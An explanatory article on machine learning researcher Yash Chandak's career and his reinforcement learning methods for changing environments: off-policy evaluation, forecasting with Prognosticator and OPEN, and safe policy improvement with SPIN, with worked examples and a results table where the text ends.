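# Yash Chandak: career and research on safe reinforcement learning

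## Who is Yash Chandak, and how did his career develop?

Yash Chandak is a machine learning researcher who works on reinforcement learning, which trains a system to choose a series of actions that collects as much reward as possible. He earned his doctorate at the University of Massachusetts Amherst in 2022 under Philip Thomas, then became a postdoc with Emma Brunskill at Stanford University. In 2024 he joined Cohere, which builds large language models for businesses.

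Most reinforcement learning methods assume that the world in which the system acts stays the same. Chandak's best-developed line of work, which makes up a good part of what he has published since 2020, is about how to evaluate, improve and safeguard a system without that assumption. In his dissertation, *Reinforcement Learning for Non-Stationary Problems*, Chandak (2022) gives automated healthcare as a case where the assumption fails, because people's behaviour and interests shift over time. A method that ignores such shifts can lag behind them or, worse, come with a false safety guarantee.

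### From Chennai to Cohere

Chandak finished his bachelor's degree in computer science at the Vellore Institute of Technology in Chennai in 2017, according to *About Me*, a timeline on his website. He began doing research while still a student. In 2015 he took part in the Aspiring Researcher Challenge, an initiative of professors at the University of California and Stanford, where James Davis and Rajan Vaish advised him. He wrote his first paper, about dividing tasks between people and machines, with both of them and several dozen others. In 2016 he interned at India's Defence Research and Development Organisation and at the University of Technology of Troyes in France.

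Chandak then interned with Balaraman Ravindran at the Indian Institute of Technology, Madras, in 2017. The dblp bibliography page *Yash Chandak* lists two papers with Ravindran for 2018, both on learning from graphs (data in the form of linked items) rather than reinforcement learning. But Ravindran had completed his doctorate in 2004 under Andrew Barto, who founded the Autonomous Learning Laboratory, the reinforcement learning laboratory at Amherst that Chandak later joined. The laboratory lists Chandak among its doctoral alumni, with Thomas as adviser and 2022 as the year. It describes its emphasis as AI safety and reinforcement learning, "particularly the intersection of these two areas".

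Chandak received his master's degree at Amherst in 2020 and his doctorate in 2022. He interned with Georgios Theocharous at Adobe Research in San Jose in 2018 and 2019. Sridhar Mahadevan, a former director of the Amherst laboratory, also advised him during the second internship. In 2022 he interned at Google DeepMind in London, where Diana Borsa, Mohammad Gheshlaghi Azar, Will Dabney and Rémi Munos advised him. He began his Stanford postdoc the same year.

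The same fairly small group of people appears at almost every stage of Chandak's career. Dabney, like Ravindran, was a doctoral student of Barto's. Stanford University's *Group*, the page of Brunskill's research group, lists Thomas and Azar as former postdocs. Azar and Yannis Flet-Berliac, another Brunskill postdoc, later went to Cohere, and both co-authored a 2024 paper with Chandak on tuning language models.

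Chandak was certainly working at Cohere at the end of 2025 and has likely stayed there since. On 27 December 2025, the "About" page of his website described him as a "member of the technical staff at Cohere". On the site's front page, he still described himself as a postdoc at Stanford on 26 January 2026, but that page is almost certainly out of date. The newest publication it describes dates from a 2024 conference, while Chandak's name is on Cohere's 2025 report on its Command A model. He is also not among the current postdocs in the May 2026 version of Stanford University's *Emma Brunskill*, her faculty profile. As of 29 November 2026, Brunskill's group page lists him among the alumni with the note "next: research scientist, Cohere", which records where he went after Stanford and not necessarily where he works now.

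### The main collaborators

Author lists don't show who had which idea, so the best guide to each collaborator's part is that person's other work. Thomas specialises in high-confidence methods, which give a best estimate and a bound that holds with a probability the user chooses, such as 95%. His 2015 dissertation under Barto was titled *Safe Reinforcement Learning*, according to the Mathematics Genealogy Project's page *Philip S Thomas*. In 2019 he, Brunskill, Barto and three others published *Preventing Undesirable Behavior of Intelligent Machines* in the journal Science. It sets out a framework for designing Seldonian algorithms, which are learning algorithms that let a user define undesirable behaviour and that limit the probability of returning a solution that breaks the user's constraint. In the team's experiments, these algorithms avoided dangerous behaviour that standard ones produced.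 In one chapter of his dissertation, Chandak develops a Seldonian algorithm for changing environments.

Theocharous brought in recommendation problems, in which a system decides what to show a user next and that choice also affects what the user does later. He co-wrote Chandak's papers about action sets and both 2020 papers about changing environments, and he led a 2020 paper with Chandak and Thomas on "strategic" recommendation. A simulated recommender system then became one of the test environments in Chandak's dissertation.

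Martha White, a reinforcement learning researcher at the University of Alberta, also co-wrote both 2020 papers and a 2023 paper about reusing old data in changing environments. Her contribution to them is harder to identify. Shiv Shankar gets less attention than any of these people but co-wrote six of Chandak's works between 2020 and 2024, including the 2020 paper on forecasting a policy's performance and the 2022 paper on change that the system itself causes.

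Brunskill served on Chandak's dissertation committee before she hired him. By 2021, she had also co-authored a paper with him that won a best paper award at the 2022 RLDM conference.

### The decision problem

An insulin pump is a convenient example, similar to one of Chandak's own. The dissertation includes tests on a simulated diabetes patient whose blood glucose rises and then falls after meals.

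Suppose the pump sets a dose every hour. It bases the dose at hour t on a *state* S_t, which might include the latest glucose reading and recent doses and meals. The dose is the *action* A_t. The pump then receives a *reward* R_t, a number the designers set up to be high when glucose stays in the healthy range and low when it strays. The *policy* is the rule the system uses to choose an action in each state. In this literature the rule usually involves chance, so π(a|s) is the probability that policy π takes action a in state s.

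One complete run of interaction is an *episode*. In Chandak's diabetes example that is 24 hours. The *return* of an episode is its total reward, usually with a discount that makes later rewards count for less:

G = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

where γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, three rewards of 1, 0 and 1 give a return of 1 + 0 + 0.81 = 1.81. The same policy will have good days and bad days, so its *performance* J(π) is the expected return, the average over all the days that might happen.

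The standard model for this is the *Markov decision process*, or MDP. It consists of states, actions, rewards and transition probabilities P(s′|s, a), which give the probability of each next state s′ after action a in state s. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the patient reached that state. A real pump never has access to the full state, since the patient may be developing an infection that no glucose reading shows yet. The dissertation therefore starts from a more general model, the partially observable MDP, in which the system gets only an observation of the state.

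The pump has a decision process for each day, written M₁, M₂, M₃ and so on. The problem is *stationary* if these processes are all the same, though days can still differ by luck. It is *non-stationary* if the transition probabilities or rewards change from one day to the next. Chandak separates two causes of such change. In *passive* non-stationarity, the change has nothing to do with the pump, as when the patient falls ill or starts a new job with different mealtimes. In *active* non-stationarity, the pump's past doses have helped to change the patient, as when the patient learns that the pump can handle large dinners and begins to eat more of them. Chandak calls a combination of the two *hybrid* non-stationarity.

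### Early work on large and changing sets of actions

Chandak's first reinforcement learning papers are about the actions an agent can choose from. A pump might choose among a dozen doses, but a recommender system can have thousands of items. If the system learns about each item separately, it has to try each one many times and can't apply what it learns about one item to similar ones.

In *Learning Action Representations for Reinforcement Learning* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2019), Chandak, Theocharous, Thomas and two colleagues split the policy into two parts. The first uses the state to pick a point e in a low-dimensional space, and the second is a function f that turns the point into an action, a = f(e). The system learns this space from experience. Actions with similar effects end up near each other, so a reward for one action also makes its neighbours more likely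 to be chosen. The paper gives conditions under which the learning converges, and the team tested the method on large real-world problems.

*Lifelong Learning with a Changing Action Set* (AAAI 2020) addresses systems that gain new actions while in use, as when a shop adds products. A policy with one output for each action has no output for a new one. Chandak, Theocharous, Chris Nota and Thomas used the same division to solve this problem. Their algorithm alternates between inferring the structure of the action space and improving a policy that works in that space. When the set grows, the function f must be adapted to include the new actions, but what the policy has learned about the space remains useful. They again tested the method on large real-world problems. A companion paper at the same conference addressed the case where some actions are only sometimes available.

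Chandak took an early interest in problems that change over time. In 2018, the year of his first Adobe internship, he had a workshop paper on "dynamic" action sets. From 2020 on, he studied changes in the transition probabilities and rewards, which required a way to evaluate a policy from old data.

### Judging a policy from another policy's data

*Off-policy evaluation* means estimating how one policy would perform from data collected under another. For example, a hospital could use records from its old dosing policy to estimate how well a new one would work without trying it on patients. Chandak, Niekum, da Silva and colleagues (2021) observe in *Universal Off-Policy Evaluation* that most such methods estimate the expected return. Their own method also estimates other properties of the return.

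The basic tool is *importance sampling*. It multiplies each recorded reward by a ratio:

ρ = π_new(a|s) / π_old(a|s)

If the old policy took an action with probability 0.25 and the new one would take it with probability 0.5, then ρ = 2 and the reward counts double. This corrects for the action appearing in the record half as often as it would have under the new policy.

A small example shows that the correction gives the right answer. In it, the pump chooses once a day between a high dose that always earns a reward of 1 and a low dose that always earns 0.4. The old policy chose the high dose a quarter of the time, so 100 days of records contain 25 high-dose days and 75 low-dose days (ignoring luck), with an average reward of 0.55. The new policy would choose each dose half the time, so its true average reward is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7. The correction recovers this figure from the records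 by weighting each high-dose day by 0.5/0.25 = 2 and each low-dose day by 0.5/0.75 = 2/3. The weighted rewards total 25 × 2 × 1 + 75 × 2/3 × 0.4 = 70, or 0.7 per day.

In general the old probability cancels:

Σ π_old(a) · [π_new(a) / π_old(a)] · r(a) = Σ π_new(a) · r(a)

where the sums run over all actions and r(a) is the expected reward of action a. The cancellation needs π_old(a) to be above zero wherever π_new(a) is. A pump that never once gave a certain dose leaves no evidence about it, and no weight can repair that. This is one reason why chance in the old policy is useful.

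The problem arises when an episode contains many decisions. The weight of a whole day is the product of its hourly ratios, ρ₀ × ρ₁ × … × ρ₂₃, because the new policy would have had to make every one of those choices to produce that day. If the same two policies choose independently each hour, a typical day under the old policy has 6 high doses out of 24 and gets the weight 2⁶ × (2/3)¹⁸, or about 0.04. A day with 12 high doses gets 2¹² × (2/3)¹², or about 32, which is 729 times as much. Such a day is typical under the new policy but occurs only about once in 200 days under the old one.

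The average weight is still exactly 1, so the estimate is right on average, but the weights vary widely. The square of one hourly ratio averages 0.25 × 4 + 0.75 × 4/9 = 4/3. Over 24 independent hours these averages multiply to (4/3)²⁴, or roughly 997, so the weight has a variance of about 996 and a standard deviation of almost 32. A few unusual days can dominate the whole estimate, and a second batch of records could easily give a very different answer. The variance grows exponentially with the length of the episode, and it also grows as the two policies move further apart.

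Chandak's dissertation includes two standard remedies in its preliminaries. *Per-decision importance sampling* multiplies each reward only by the ratios up to the hour of that reward, because a dose at noon cannot affect the reward at nine in the morning. *Weighted importance sampling* divides the weighted sum of returns by the sum of the weights instead of by the number of days, which keeps the estimate within the range of returns that the pump recorded. This introduces some bias, which shrinks as the data grow.

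Neither remedy accounts for change over time. A reweighted return from day i estimates how the new policy would have done on day i, in the process M_i. If the problem is stationary, that estimate applies equally well to tomorrow, and the hospital can average over all its records. If the patient has been changing, the average describes a mixture of the patient's past states.

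## How can past data show how a policy will perform in a changing world?

A system that learns from averages over old records falls behind when the world changes, a problem Chandak calls "performance lag" in his dissertation. Suppose a patient's insulin need rises by one unit a week, and a pump sets the next week's dose to the average need over the past ten weeks. That average equals the need at the middle of the period, so the dose will be five and a half units too low. Using only the latest week cuts the error to one unit, but then the dose depends on a single week of noisy data.

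Chandak instead forecasts a policy's performance. He estimates how the policy would have done in each past episode, looks for a trend in those estimates and extends it. This can work only if the changes have some structure, because past trends can't predict future performance if the world can change arbitrarily.

The right forecast also depends on what causes the change. Chandak writes T(m, h, m′) for the probability that decision process m′ follows process m after the interactions h. This probability is the same for every h if the change is passive, but varies with h if the change is active. When change is active, old records therefore include the old policy's effects on the patient, and a new policy might have had quite different effects.

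Chandak accepts that a patient's whole life could instead be treated as one long episode of a stationary problem, with age and illness as hidden parts of the state, but doubts that this helps. The usual algorithms need either independent episodes from the same starting point or a system that keeps returning to the same states, but patients never return to an earlier age.

### Prognosticator: extending a policy's past performance

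*Optimizing for the Future in Non-Stationary MDPs* (Chandak, Theocharous and colleagues, 2020) introduced Prognosticator, an algorithm for passive non-stationarity. In 2017, Thomas, Theocharous, Brunskill and two others had already forecast how given policies would perform, with digital marketing as the application. Prognosticator makes forecasts too, but also searches for a policy with a good one.

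The method first estimates how policy π would have performed in each past episode i. It computes this estimate, Ĵ_i(π), with per-decision importance sampling, which needs only the recorded states, actions and rewards and the old policy's probabilities of choosing those actions.

The second step fits a curve to these estimates by least squares and reads off its value at the next episode:

Ĵ_{k+1}(π) = φ(k+1) (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ Φᵀ Y

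Y is the column of estimates Ĵ_1(π) to Ĵ_k(π). The row φ(i) describes the time of episode i. For a straight line, it is (i, 1). For more flexible curves, it contains the values of waves of different frequencies at that time. Φ is the matrix made of these rows for all past episodes.

The terms multiplying Y depend only on the episode numbers, so the forecast is a weighted sum of the past estimates. For a straight line fitted to episodes 1 to 3, the weights for episode 4 are −2/3, 1/3 and 4/3. Suppose policy A would have scored 10, 8 and 6 in the three episodes, and policy B 2, 4 and 6. A has the higher average, 8 against 4. But the forecast for A is −2/3 × 10 + 1/3 × 8 + 4/3 × 6 = 4, and for B it is −2/3 × 2 + 1/3 × 4 + 4/3 × 6 = 8. A method that averages past scores would therefore choose A, even though B is forecast to score higher in episode 4.

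The third step improves the policy. If θ stands for the policy's adjustable parameters and w_i for the weight of episode i, then

dĴ_{k+1}/dθ = Σ w_i · dĴ_i/dθ

This gradient gives the direction in which a small change in θ raises the forecast fastest. The algorithm makes a series of these small changes, runs the resulting policy for a few episodes, adds those episodes to its data and starts again. It can also maximise the average forecast over several future episodes, which is useful when frequent updates are impractical and each policy has to stay in use for a while.

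Because of the negative weight, a lower score in an old episode can raise the forecast. If A had scored 7 instead of 10 in episode 1, the trend would have been less steeply downward and its forecast would have been 6 instead of 4. The algorithm therefore pushes the policy towards lower performance in some old episodes. A method that gives every episode a positive weight can't reward lower scores in this way, however strongly it favours recent data. In the example, A did at least as well as B in every episode, so any such method would rank A level with B or ahead.

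If the three estimates are independent and equally noisy, the forecast has seven times the variance of a plain average, because the squares of its weights add up to 7/3 instead of 1/3. The weights themselves add up to 1, so in a stationary world the forecast is still right on average. Chandak and colleagues prove this in general for their least-squares version.

A weighted version of the algorithm fits the curve to the recorded returns G_i and multiplies each squared error by the importance ratio of the whole episode, so episodes that would have been typical under the new policy count for more. If the curve is a constant, this reduces to ordinary weighted importance sampling. Another modification adds a bonus for keeping the policy random, which lets the system detect changes in situations it would otherwise avoid and keeps later importance ratios manageable. The algorithm was sensitive to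 the size of this bonus. If the bonus is too large, the policy adapts slowly, and if it is too small, the policy overfits the forecast and becomes nearly deterministic.

### How well did Prognosticator work?

Chandak and colleagues tested both versions in three simulations:

- **A recommender system** chose among five items whose rewards rose and fell in seasonal cycles.
- **A goal-reaching agent** had up to 15 moves to reach a target whose position slowly shifted between episodes.
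- **A simulated diabetes patient** had body parameters, such as insulin sensitivity, that oscillated between two known settings. The policy tuned two numbers in a standard formula for the insulin dose.

In each simulation they varied the speed of change, starting from zero. They compared Prognosticator with two baselines based on the adaptation steps of earlier methods. One fine-tunes the policy on the newest data and discards the rest, while the other maximises performance over all past and current data, weighted equally.

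The measure was regret, the total gap between the best achievable performance and the performance the algorithm actually reached:

Regret = Σ J*_k − Σ J_k(π_k)

where J*_k is the performance of the best policy for episode k. Only the recommender simulation gives the true J*_k. For the other two, the team used the highest return that any of the tested algorithms obtained in that episode, so those figures rank the algorithms without showing how close any of them came to the optimum.

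When nothing changed in the recommender system, all the methods did about equally well, though the baseline that uses all the data did slightly better. As the system changed faster, both baselines got worse quickly, and both versions of Prognosticator held up better. The goal-reaching results were similar. In the diabetes simulation, only the weighted version did well. Doses there vary continuously, which makes importance sampling much noisier, and the unweighted version did no better than the baseline that treats all past data equally.

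The ranking is fairly convincing for these three problems, but the test conditions were favorable to the method in two ways. First, the team tried 2,000 combinations of settings for each algorithm in each environment, with 30 trials per combination (10 for diabetes), and reported the best. Chandak warns in his dissertation that best results can mislead, because they show what an algorithm can achieve rather than what it is likely to achieve. Second, at least two of the three simulated environments changed in cycles, and the algorithm fitted curves made of waves. A straight line performed poorly when the team tried it in the recommender system. A user who doesn't know the shape of the trend could easily choose a worse curve than the researchers did.

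### OPEN: when the policy causes the change

Prognosticator assumes that the actions taken don't cause any of the trends in the system. Chandak's dissertation uses the example of a robot to show how this assumption can fail. The robot does one task a day, earning a reward of 10 if it runs and 8 if it walks. Running wears out its motors, which reduces later rewards for both running and walking.

Suppose each day of running cuts all later rewards by 5%. On any given day, running still yields a quarter more reward than walking, so a method that treats the decline as externally caused will always choose running. But after five days of running, running yields only 7.7, while a robot that had always walked would still get 8. By the eleventh day, the walking robot has the higher total, 88 against about 86.

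*Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments* (Chandak, Shankar and colleagues, 2023; NeurIPS 2022) presents a method for such cases called OPEN, which handles passive, active and hybrid non-stationarity. The method rests on the assumption that performance may change but the way it changes stays fixed. There must be a stable rule that links a policy's recent performance, and the policy the robot follows today, to how well the policy being evaluated would do tomorrow.

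OPEN first asks how the new policy would have performed in each past episode, and answers with importance sampling, as Prognosticator does. That isn't enough here. If the old policy ran a lot, the record shows walking getting worse over time, but the running caused the decline. The method therefore needs a second counterfactual: how would the new policy have done on day i+1 if the robot had also followed it on day i? Chandak and colleagues prove that one more importance ratio gives the answer:

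E_π[J_{i+1}(π) | J_i(π)] = E_old[ρ_i Ĵ_{i+1}(π) | M_i]

where ρ_i is the ratio for the whole of episode i, and the right-hand side is an average over data from the old policy.

Suppose the old policy tossed a fair coin each day to choose between running and walking, and the robot's motors were new on day 1. A robot that always walks would earn 8 on day 2, which is the value to be estimated. Correcting only for the choice on day 2 gives an estimate of 7.8, because it keeps all the walks on that day, and half of them came after a run and earned 7.6. The second ratio is 2 if the robot walked on day 1 and 0 if it ran, so it removes the walks that followed a run, and the estimate becomes 8.

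The next step is to learn the rule that links one day's performance to the next. Suppose the rule is J_{i+1} = θJ_i, with θ = 0.95 for a policy that loses 5% a day. The obvious approach is to regress the estimates for day i+1 on those for day i. But the estimates for day i are noisy, and noise in the input of a regression doesn't average out. With plenty of data, the regression settles on

θ × S / (S + N)

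where S is the average squared performance and N is the variance of the noise. If the two are equal, the regression gives 0.475 instead of 0.95, and the forecast has the robot losing more than half its performance every day. Importance sampling often produces far more noise than that.

OPEN deals with this by *instrumental-variable regression*, a technique from statistics and economics. An instrument is a quantity that is correlated with the true input but not with its noise. The estimate for the day before, Ĵ_{i−1}, can serve as one. OPEN first predicts Ĵ_i from Ĵ_{i−1}, which gives a smoother version of the input, and then regresses the corrected estimate for day i+1 on that prediction. In the simplest linear case, the two stages reduce to

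θ̂ = Σ Ĵ_{i−1} ρ_i Ĵ_{i+1} / Σ Ĵ_{i−1} Ĵ_i

The noise in Ĵ_i now multiplies a quantity uncorrelated with it, so the noise averages out. For linear rules, Chandak and colleagues prove that θ̂ converges to the true θ as the number of episodes grows.

The estimate becomes very unstable when performance on one day barely predicts performance on the next, because the denominator is then close to zero. The team found that the previous day's estimate was too noisy to be a good instrument in practice, so they replaced it with the raw return and a weighted estimate. They also moved the importance ratios from the targets to the squared errors to reduce the variance.

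The last step is an *autoregressive* forecast, which predicts each value from the ones before it. OPEN predicts performance in the next episode from recent episodes, then uses that prediction to predict the episode after it, and so on. It often needs several past episodes to do this. If performance follows a wave, for example, it takes two successive values to show whether the wave is rising or falling.

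### What OPEN got right, and where it fails

The team tested OPEN on the robot and three other simulations. In one, a car had to climb a hill, and its engine weakened more the faster the car had driven. Another was the diabetes patient, whose changes were purely passive. In the third, the policy dispatched four air ambulances across 34 zones of a conflict region. The non-stationarity there was hybrid, because the rate of urgent calls oscillated and heavily used ambulances became slower.

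Each method received 2,000 past episodes and predicted how a different policy would perform over the next 200. The researchers calculated the true performance by copying the simulated world at that point and averaging the policy's performance over 30 possible futures. They ran 30 trials for each method at each speed of change and measured *bias*, the distance between the average prediction and the true performance, and mean squared error, which also includes the scatter of individual predictions.

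Weighted importance sampling, which does not account for change, worked well when the world stayed the same, but its bias grew as the world changed faster. Prognosticator's weighted version followed the trends better but still did worse than OPEN. In the robot simulation, where the new policy ran more often than the old one, OPEN correctly predicted that performance would fall faster after the switch than it had in the past data.

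OPEN also did better than Prognosticator on the diabetes patient, although Prognosticator was designed for passive change. Chandak and colleagues attribute this to Prognosticator's curve fitting. A curve with too few waves misses the trend, while one with too many fits the noise and extrapolates badly. The result is good evidence that OPEN's autoregressive forecast is an improvement apart from the correction for active change.

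When the world changed quickly, however, OPEN's predictions sometimes varied widely and its squared error rose. The data were also favourable, because in every simulation except the robot, the old policy was an equal mixture of the new policy and random choice, so no single importance ratio could exceed 2. A hospital's actual records might be much less favourable.

Some failures can't be predicted from past performance, however much data there is. Chandak and colleagues describe an industrial motor that degrades without any effect on performance until the day it breaks, so a forecast based on its past performance would miss the breakdown. OPEN also gives a single best estimate with no margin of error, and the team writes that using it as it stands in safety-critical settings "would be irresponsible". It doesn't search for a better policy either, which the team left for later work.

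### Reusing old data without inheriting its errors

The estimates behind a forecast of this kind are noisy if each period supplies only a little data, but adding older data brings in rewards that may no longer apply. Liu, Chandak and colleagues propose a way to handle this tradeoff in *Asymptotically Unbiased Off-Policy Policy Evaluation when Reusing Old Data in Nonstationary Environments* (2023). They assume that rewards change at known times and stay fixed in between.

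Their idea comes from survey sampling, where statisticians combine a small new survey with older information about the same population. They use the old data only to build a prediction r̂ of the reward for each action, and the new data to correct it:

estimate = average predicted reward under the new policy + average of ρ × (r − r̂) over the new data

If the average reward predicted from the old data is 0.6 and the weighted errors in the new data average 0.1, the estimate is 0.7. Adding the errors keeps the estimate unbiased even when the prediction is bad, and the variance stays low when the prediction is good because the errors are small.

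Liu and colleagues then add a regression that adjusts the prediction, replacing r̂ with β₁ + β₂r̂ and fitting β₁ and β₂ to the new data. If all rewards have halved since the old data were collected, β₂ will be close to 0.5. The formula also connects several older methods. Setting β₁ and β₂ to zero gives ordinary importance sampling, and fitting β₁ while β₂ is zero gives weighted importance sampling. The regression introduces some bias because it uses the same new data twice, but the bias shrinks in proportion to 1/n for n new data points.

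They tested the estimator on a YouTube dataset with artificial, wave-like rewards, on film ratings from about 2,000 MovieLens users over 24 periods of 60 days, and on a simulated problem with ten successive decisions. It generally had lower errors than the alternatives. The results of estimators that pooled recent periods depended heavily on how many periods they included. On MovieLens, pooling even one earlier period introduced so much bias that their margins of error became unreliable.

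The team also used Prognosticator's curve fitting on the estimates to predict performance in the next period. The new estimator gave the best forecasts except on MovieLens when there was little data. Some of the pooled estimators forecast badly despite having low errors for the current period. Liu and colleagues suspect that this is because fitting a curve cancels random noise but not bias, so a noisy estimate that is right on average can produce better forecasts than a biased one with lower error.

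### Forecasting the world instead of the score

All of these methods forecast a single number, the policy's performance. This keeps them simple even when the problem has a huge number of states, but it also explains the failure with the motor. Other researchers forecast the decision process itself and then look for a policy that suits it.

*Tempo Adaptation in Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning* (2023) presents a framework of this kind called ProST. ProST assumes that a parameter fully describes how the world is changing and that the system gets a noisy reading of that parameter after every episode. It predicts the parameter's next value from recent readings, estimates the next episode's transition probabilities and rewards, and optimises a policy for them.

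With a sensor for motor wear, such a method could detect a decline that the scores don't show, but someone would still have to know how wear affects performance. Chandak and colleagues similarly argue that predicting any hidden cause is of little use unless its effect on performance is also regular enough to predict. The failure of a motor that works perfectly until it snaps is hard to predict with either approach, unless the data include earlier breakdowns.

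*Predictive Control and Regret Analysis of Non-Stationary MDP with Look-ahead Information* (2024) applies forecasts within a run instead of between episodes. At each time step, its algorithm takes forecasts of the rewards r̂ and transition probabilities P̂ for the next k steps and works backwards from the last one. The value of a state s at each step is

max over a of [ r̂(s, a) + Σ P̂(s′|s, a) · v(s′) ]

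where v(s′) is the value already calculated for the next state s′. The algorithm takes the first action of the resulting plan, then gets new forecasts and plans again. It avoids importance sampling and its variance altogether, but it needs a forecast for every state and action, which is what Chandak's approach was designed to do without.

The paper also analyses the algorithm's regret mathematically. Prognosticator is also designed to minimise regret, but Chandak and colleagues prove their results about its forecasts only for stationary problems. Their evidence that it achieves low regret in a changing world comes from the three simulations.

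## How can a system be updated safely while its environment changes?

Prognosticator might forecast a score of 12 for a new dosing policy and 8 for the old one, but the difference could be noise. A hospital that switched policies on that basis might harm its patient. SPIN, short for "Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary Settings", adds a test that a new policy must pass before it replaces the old one. Chandak, Jordan and colleagues presented it in *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs*, a spotlight paper at NeurIPS 2020.

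"Safe" has a narrow meaning here. If π_safe is the existing policy and k is the latest episode, the new policy has to satisfy

Pr( J_{k+δ}(π_new) ≥ J_{k+δ}(π_safe) ) ≥ 1 − α

where δ is the number of episodes ahead and α is the risk that the user accepts. With daily episodes, α = 0.05 and δ = 7, there must be at least a 95% chance that the new policy will do no worse in a week's time than the old one would do then. The old policy's performance today doesn't matter. If an illness makes every policy worse, the new one can score lower than the old one does now and still count as safe. An algorithm that never changes the policy also meets the condition, so the team measured improvement as well as safety.

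### Seldonian algorithms

SPIN is based on the Seldonian framework from *Preventing Undesirable Behavior of Intelligent Machines*, which Thomas, da Silva and colleagues named after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. The user supplies a function g that is positive when a solution is unacceptable. Given data D, the algorithm a must satisfy

Pr( g(a(D)) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − α

Under the usual approach, the user adds a penalty to the reward and has to work out how large to make it. In the Seldonian framework, the algorithm's designer has to ensure the constraint holds.

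Thomas and colleagues compared a standard algorithm with a Seldonian algorithm on a simulated diabetes patient. The standard algorithm often proposed policies that made low blood sugar more common, even though its reward penalised low blood sugar. The Seldonian algorithm never did so in 200 trials, and it could improve the treatment with one to five months of data. It used some of the data to choose a candidate policy and the rest to test it. When no candidate passes, such an algorithm returns "No Solution Found". The guarantee is probabilistic because, according to the University of Massachusetts' *AI Safety* website, an algorithm that needed certainty could never act.

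SPIN uses the same procedure but defines undesirable behaviour only as performing worse than the old policy. Thomas and colleagues point out that this definition doesn't work when the reward doesn't accurately reflect which behaviour is undesirable. If an insulin pump's reward gives too little weight to low blood sugar, a policy could pass SPIN's test and still cause more of it.

### Why limits on change are not enough

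To rule out arbitrary change, earlier researchers typically limited how much the transition probabilities and rewards could vary, but Chandak and colleagues show that performance can still change a great deal. Suppose the expected reward of any action changes by at most ε_R from one episode to the next. Suppose also that the transition probabilities after any action change by at most ε_P, adding up the absolute changes over all possible next states. Then a policy's performance changes per episode by at most

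L = γR_max ε_P / (1 − γ)² + ε_R / (1 − γ)

where R_max is the largest possible size of a reward. With γ = 0.99, R_max = 1, ε_P = 0.001 and ε_R = 0, this gives 0.99 × 0.001 / 0.0001 = 9.9. Returns range from −100 to 100, so a tiny change in the transition probabilities may shift performance by about 5% of the whole range in a single episode.

Chandak and colleagues give an example in which performance changes by exactly L, but they set γ to 0, which removes the transition term. That term can matter almost as much as the formula implies. Suppose a machine earns 1 at every step until it breaks and −1 at every step afterwards. If the chance of a breakdown rises from zero to 0.0005 per step, ε_P is 0.001, and the expected return falls from 100 to about 90.6.

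The team therefore makes an assumption about performance itself. Each policy's performance has to follow a smooth curve, plus noise:

J_i(π) = φ(i)w + ξ_i

As in Prognosticator, φ(i) describes the time of episode i. The curve's coefficients are in w, and ξ_i is noise that averages zero and is independent between episodes. Each policy can have its own coefficients, and some episodes can be noisier than others. Methods that assume stationarity handle the special case where the curve is a horizontal line.

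The assumption fails if performance changes suddenly, as when a robot is damaged or gets better sensors. It also requires performance to follow one pattern over the whole history, such as a repeating cycle, because the number of coefficients stays the same as episodes accumulate. Chandak and colleagues suggest checking how well the curve fits before applying the method.

### How SPIN chooses a policy

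SPIN repeats four steps:

1. Run the current policy for a few episodes (two to eight in the experiments) and divide the new data between a training set and a test set.
2. Use the training set to find the candidate policy with the highest lower bound on its future performance.
3. Use the test set to calculate a lower bound for the candidate and an upper bound for the old policy.
4. Switch to the candidate if its lower bound is higher than the old policy's upper bound. Otherwise, use the old policy.

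Suppose the forecasts are 12 ± 3 for the candidate and 8 ± 2 for the old policy. The candidate's lower bound is 9 and the old policy's upper bound is 10, so SPIN keeps the old policy. With more data, the forecasts might be 12 ± 1.5 and 8 ± 1. The bounds are then 10.5 and 9, so SPIN switches to the candidate.

Each bound can fail with probability α/2, or 2.5% if α is 5%. The system can switch to a worse policy only if at least one bound fails, which then has a probability of at most 5%. This rule is quite cautious. In the first example, if the two forecasts' errors are independent and roughly normal, the margins combine to √(3² + 2²) ≈ 3.6. The difference is then 4 ± 3.6, so a direct test of the difference would have accepted the candidate.

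The separate test set is necessary because the search compares many policies and picks the one that looks best. Suppose 100 policies are all worse than the old one, and each has an independent 2.5% chance of looking better by luck. The chance that at least one looks better is about 92%. If only the chosen policy is then tested on fresh data, its chance of looking better by luck is again 2.5%.

### The wild bootstrap

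The bounds require a margin of error for each forecast, but the patient has only one history. SPIN therefore uses the *wild bootstrap*, a technique from statistics and econometrics that creates alternative histories by randomly flipping the signs of the regression errors.

Suppose a policy's estimated scores in three episodes are 7.5, 5 and 11.5. The best-fitting straight line passes through 6, 8 and 10, so the forecast for episode 4 is 12. The errors are +1.5, −3 and +1.5. Flipping the sign of only the last error gives an alternative history of 7.5, 5 and 8.5, with a forecast of 8. Three errors allow eight combinations of signs, and the eight forecasts are 8, 10, 10, 12, 12, 14, 14 and 16. Their spread indicates how far noise could have moved the original forecast.

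For the safety test, SPIN divides the difference between each alternative forecast and the original one by a standard error calculated from that alternative history. It then multiplies the percentiles of these ratios by the original forecast's standard error to get the bounds. The experiments used 500 alternative histories for each test. The search for a candidate used 200 and took percentiles of the forecasts directly, which is faster but usually less accurate.

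Each error stays in its own episode, which matters because importance sampling makes some estimates much noisier than others. A bootstrap that shuffled errors between episodes would treat all the estimates as equally noisy. The standard t-test also assumes that the noise is equal, as well as normally distributed.

### Did SPIN keep its promise?

Chandak and colleagues tested SPIN in simulations of a recommender system and a diabetes patient, with a violation target of 5%. They compared it with a method whose safety test also uses bounds, but on average past performance, as if nothing changed. In each simulation, the old policy was sensible for the initial conditions. For example, the recommender showed each item with a probability proportional to its initial reward.

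The recommender results at four speeds of change were:

| | Speed 0 | Speed 1 | Speed 2 | Speed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violations, SPIN | 0% | 4.7% | 6.4% | 6.6% |
| Violations, method assuming stationarity | 0% | 19.8% | 15.3% | 11.9% |
| Violations, forecasting without a safety test | 9.4% | 37.6% | 40.2% | 38.6% |
| Gain, SPIN | 0.62 | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| Gain, method assuming stationarity | 0.85 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
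| Gain, forecasting without a safety test | 0.73 | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.19 |

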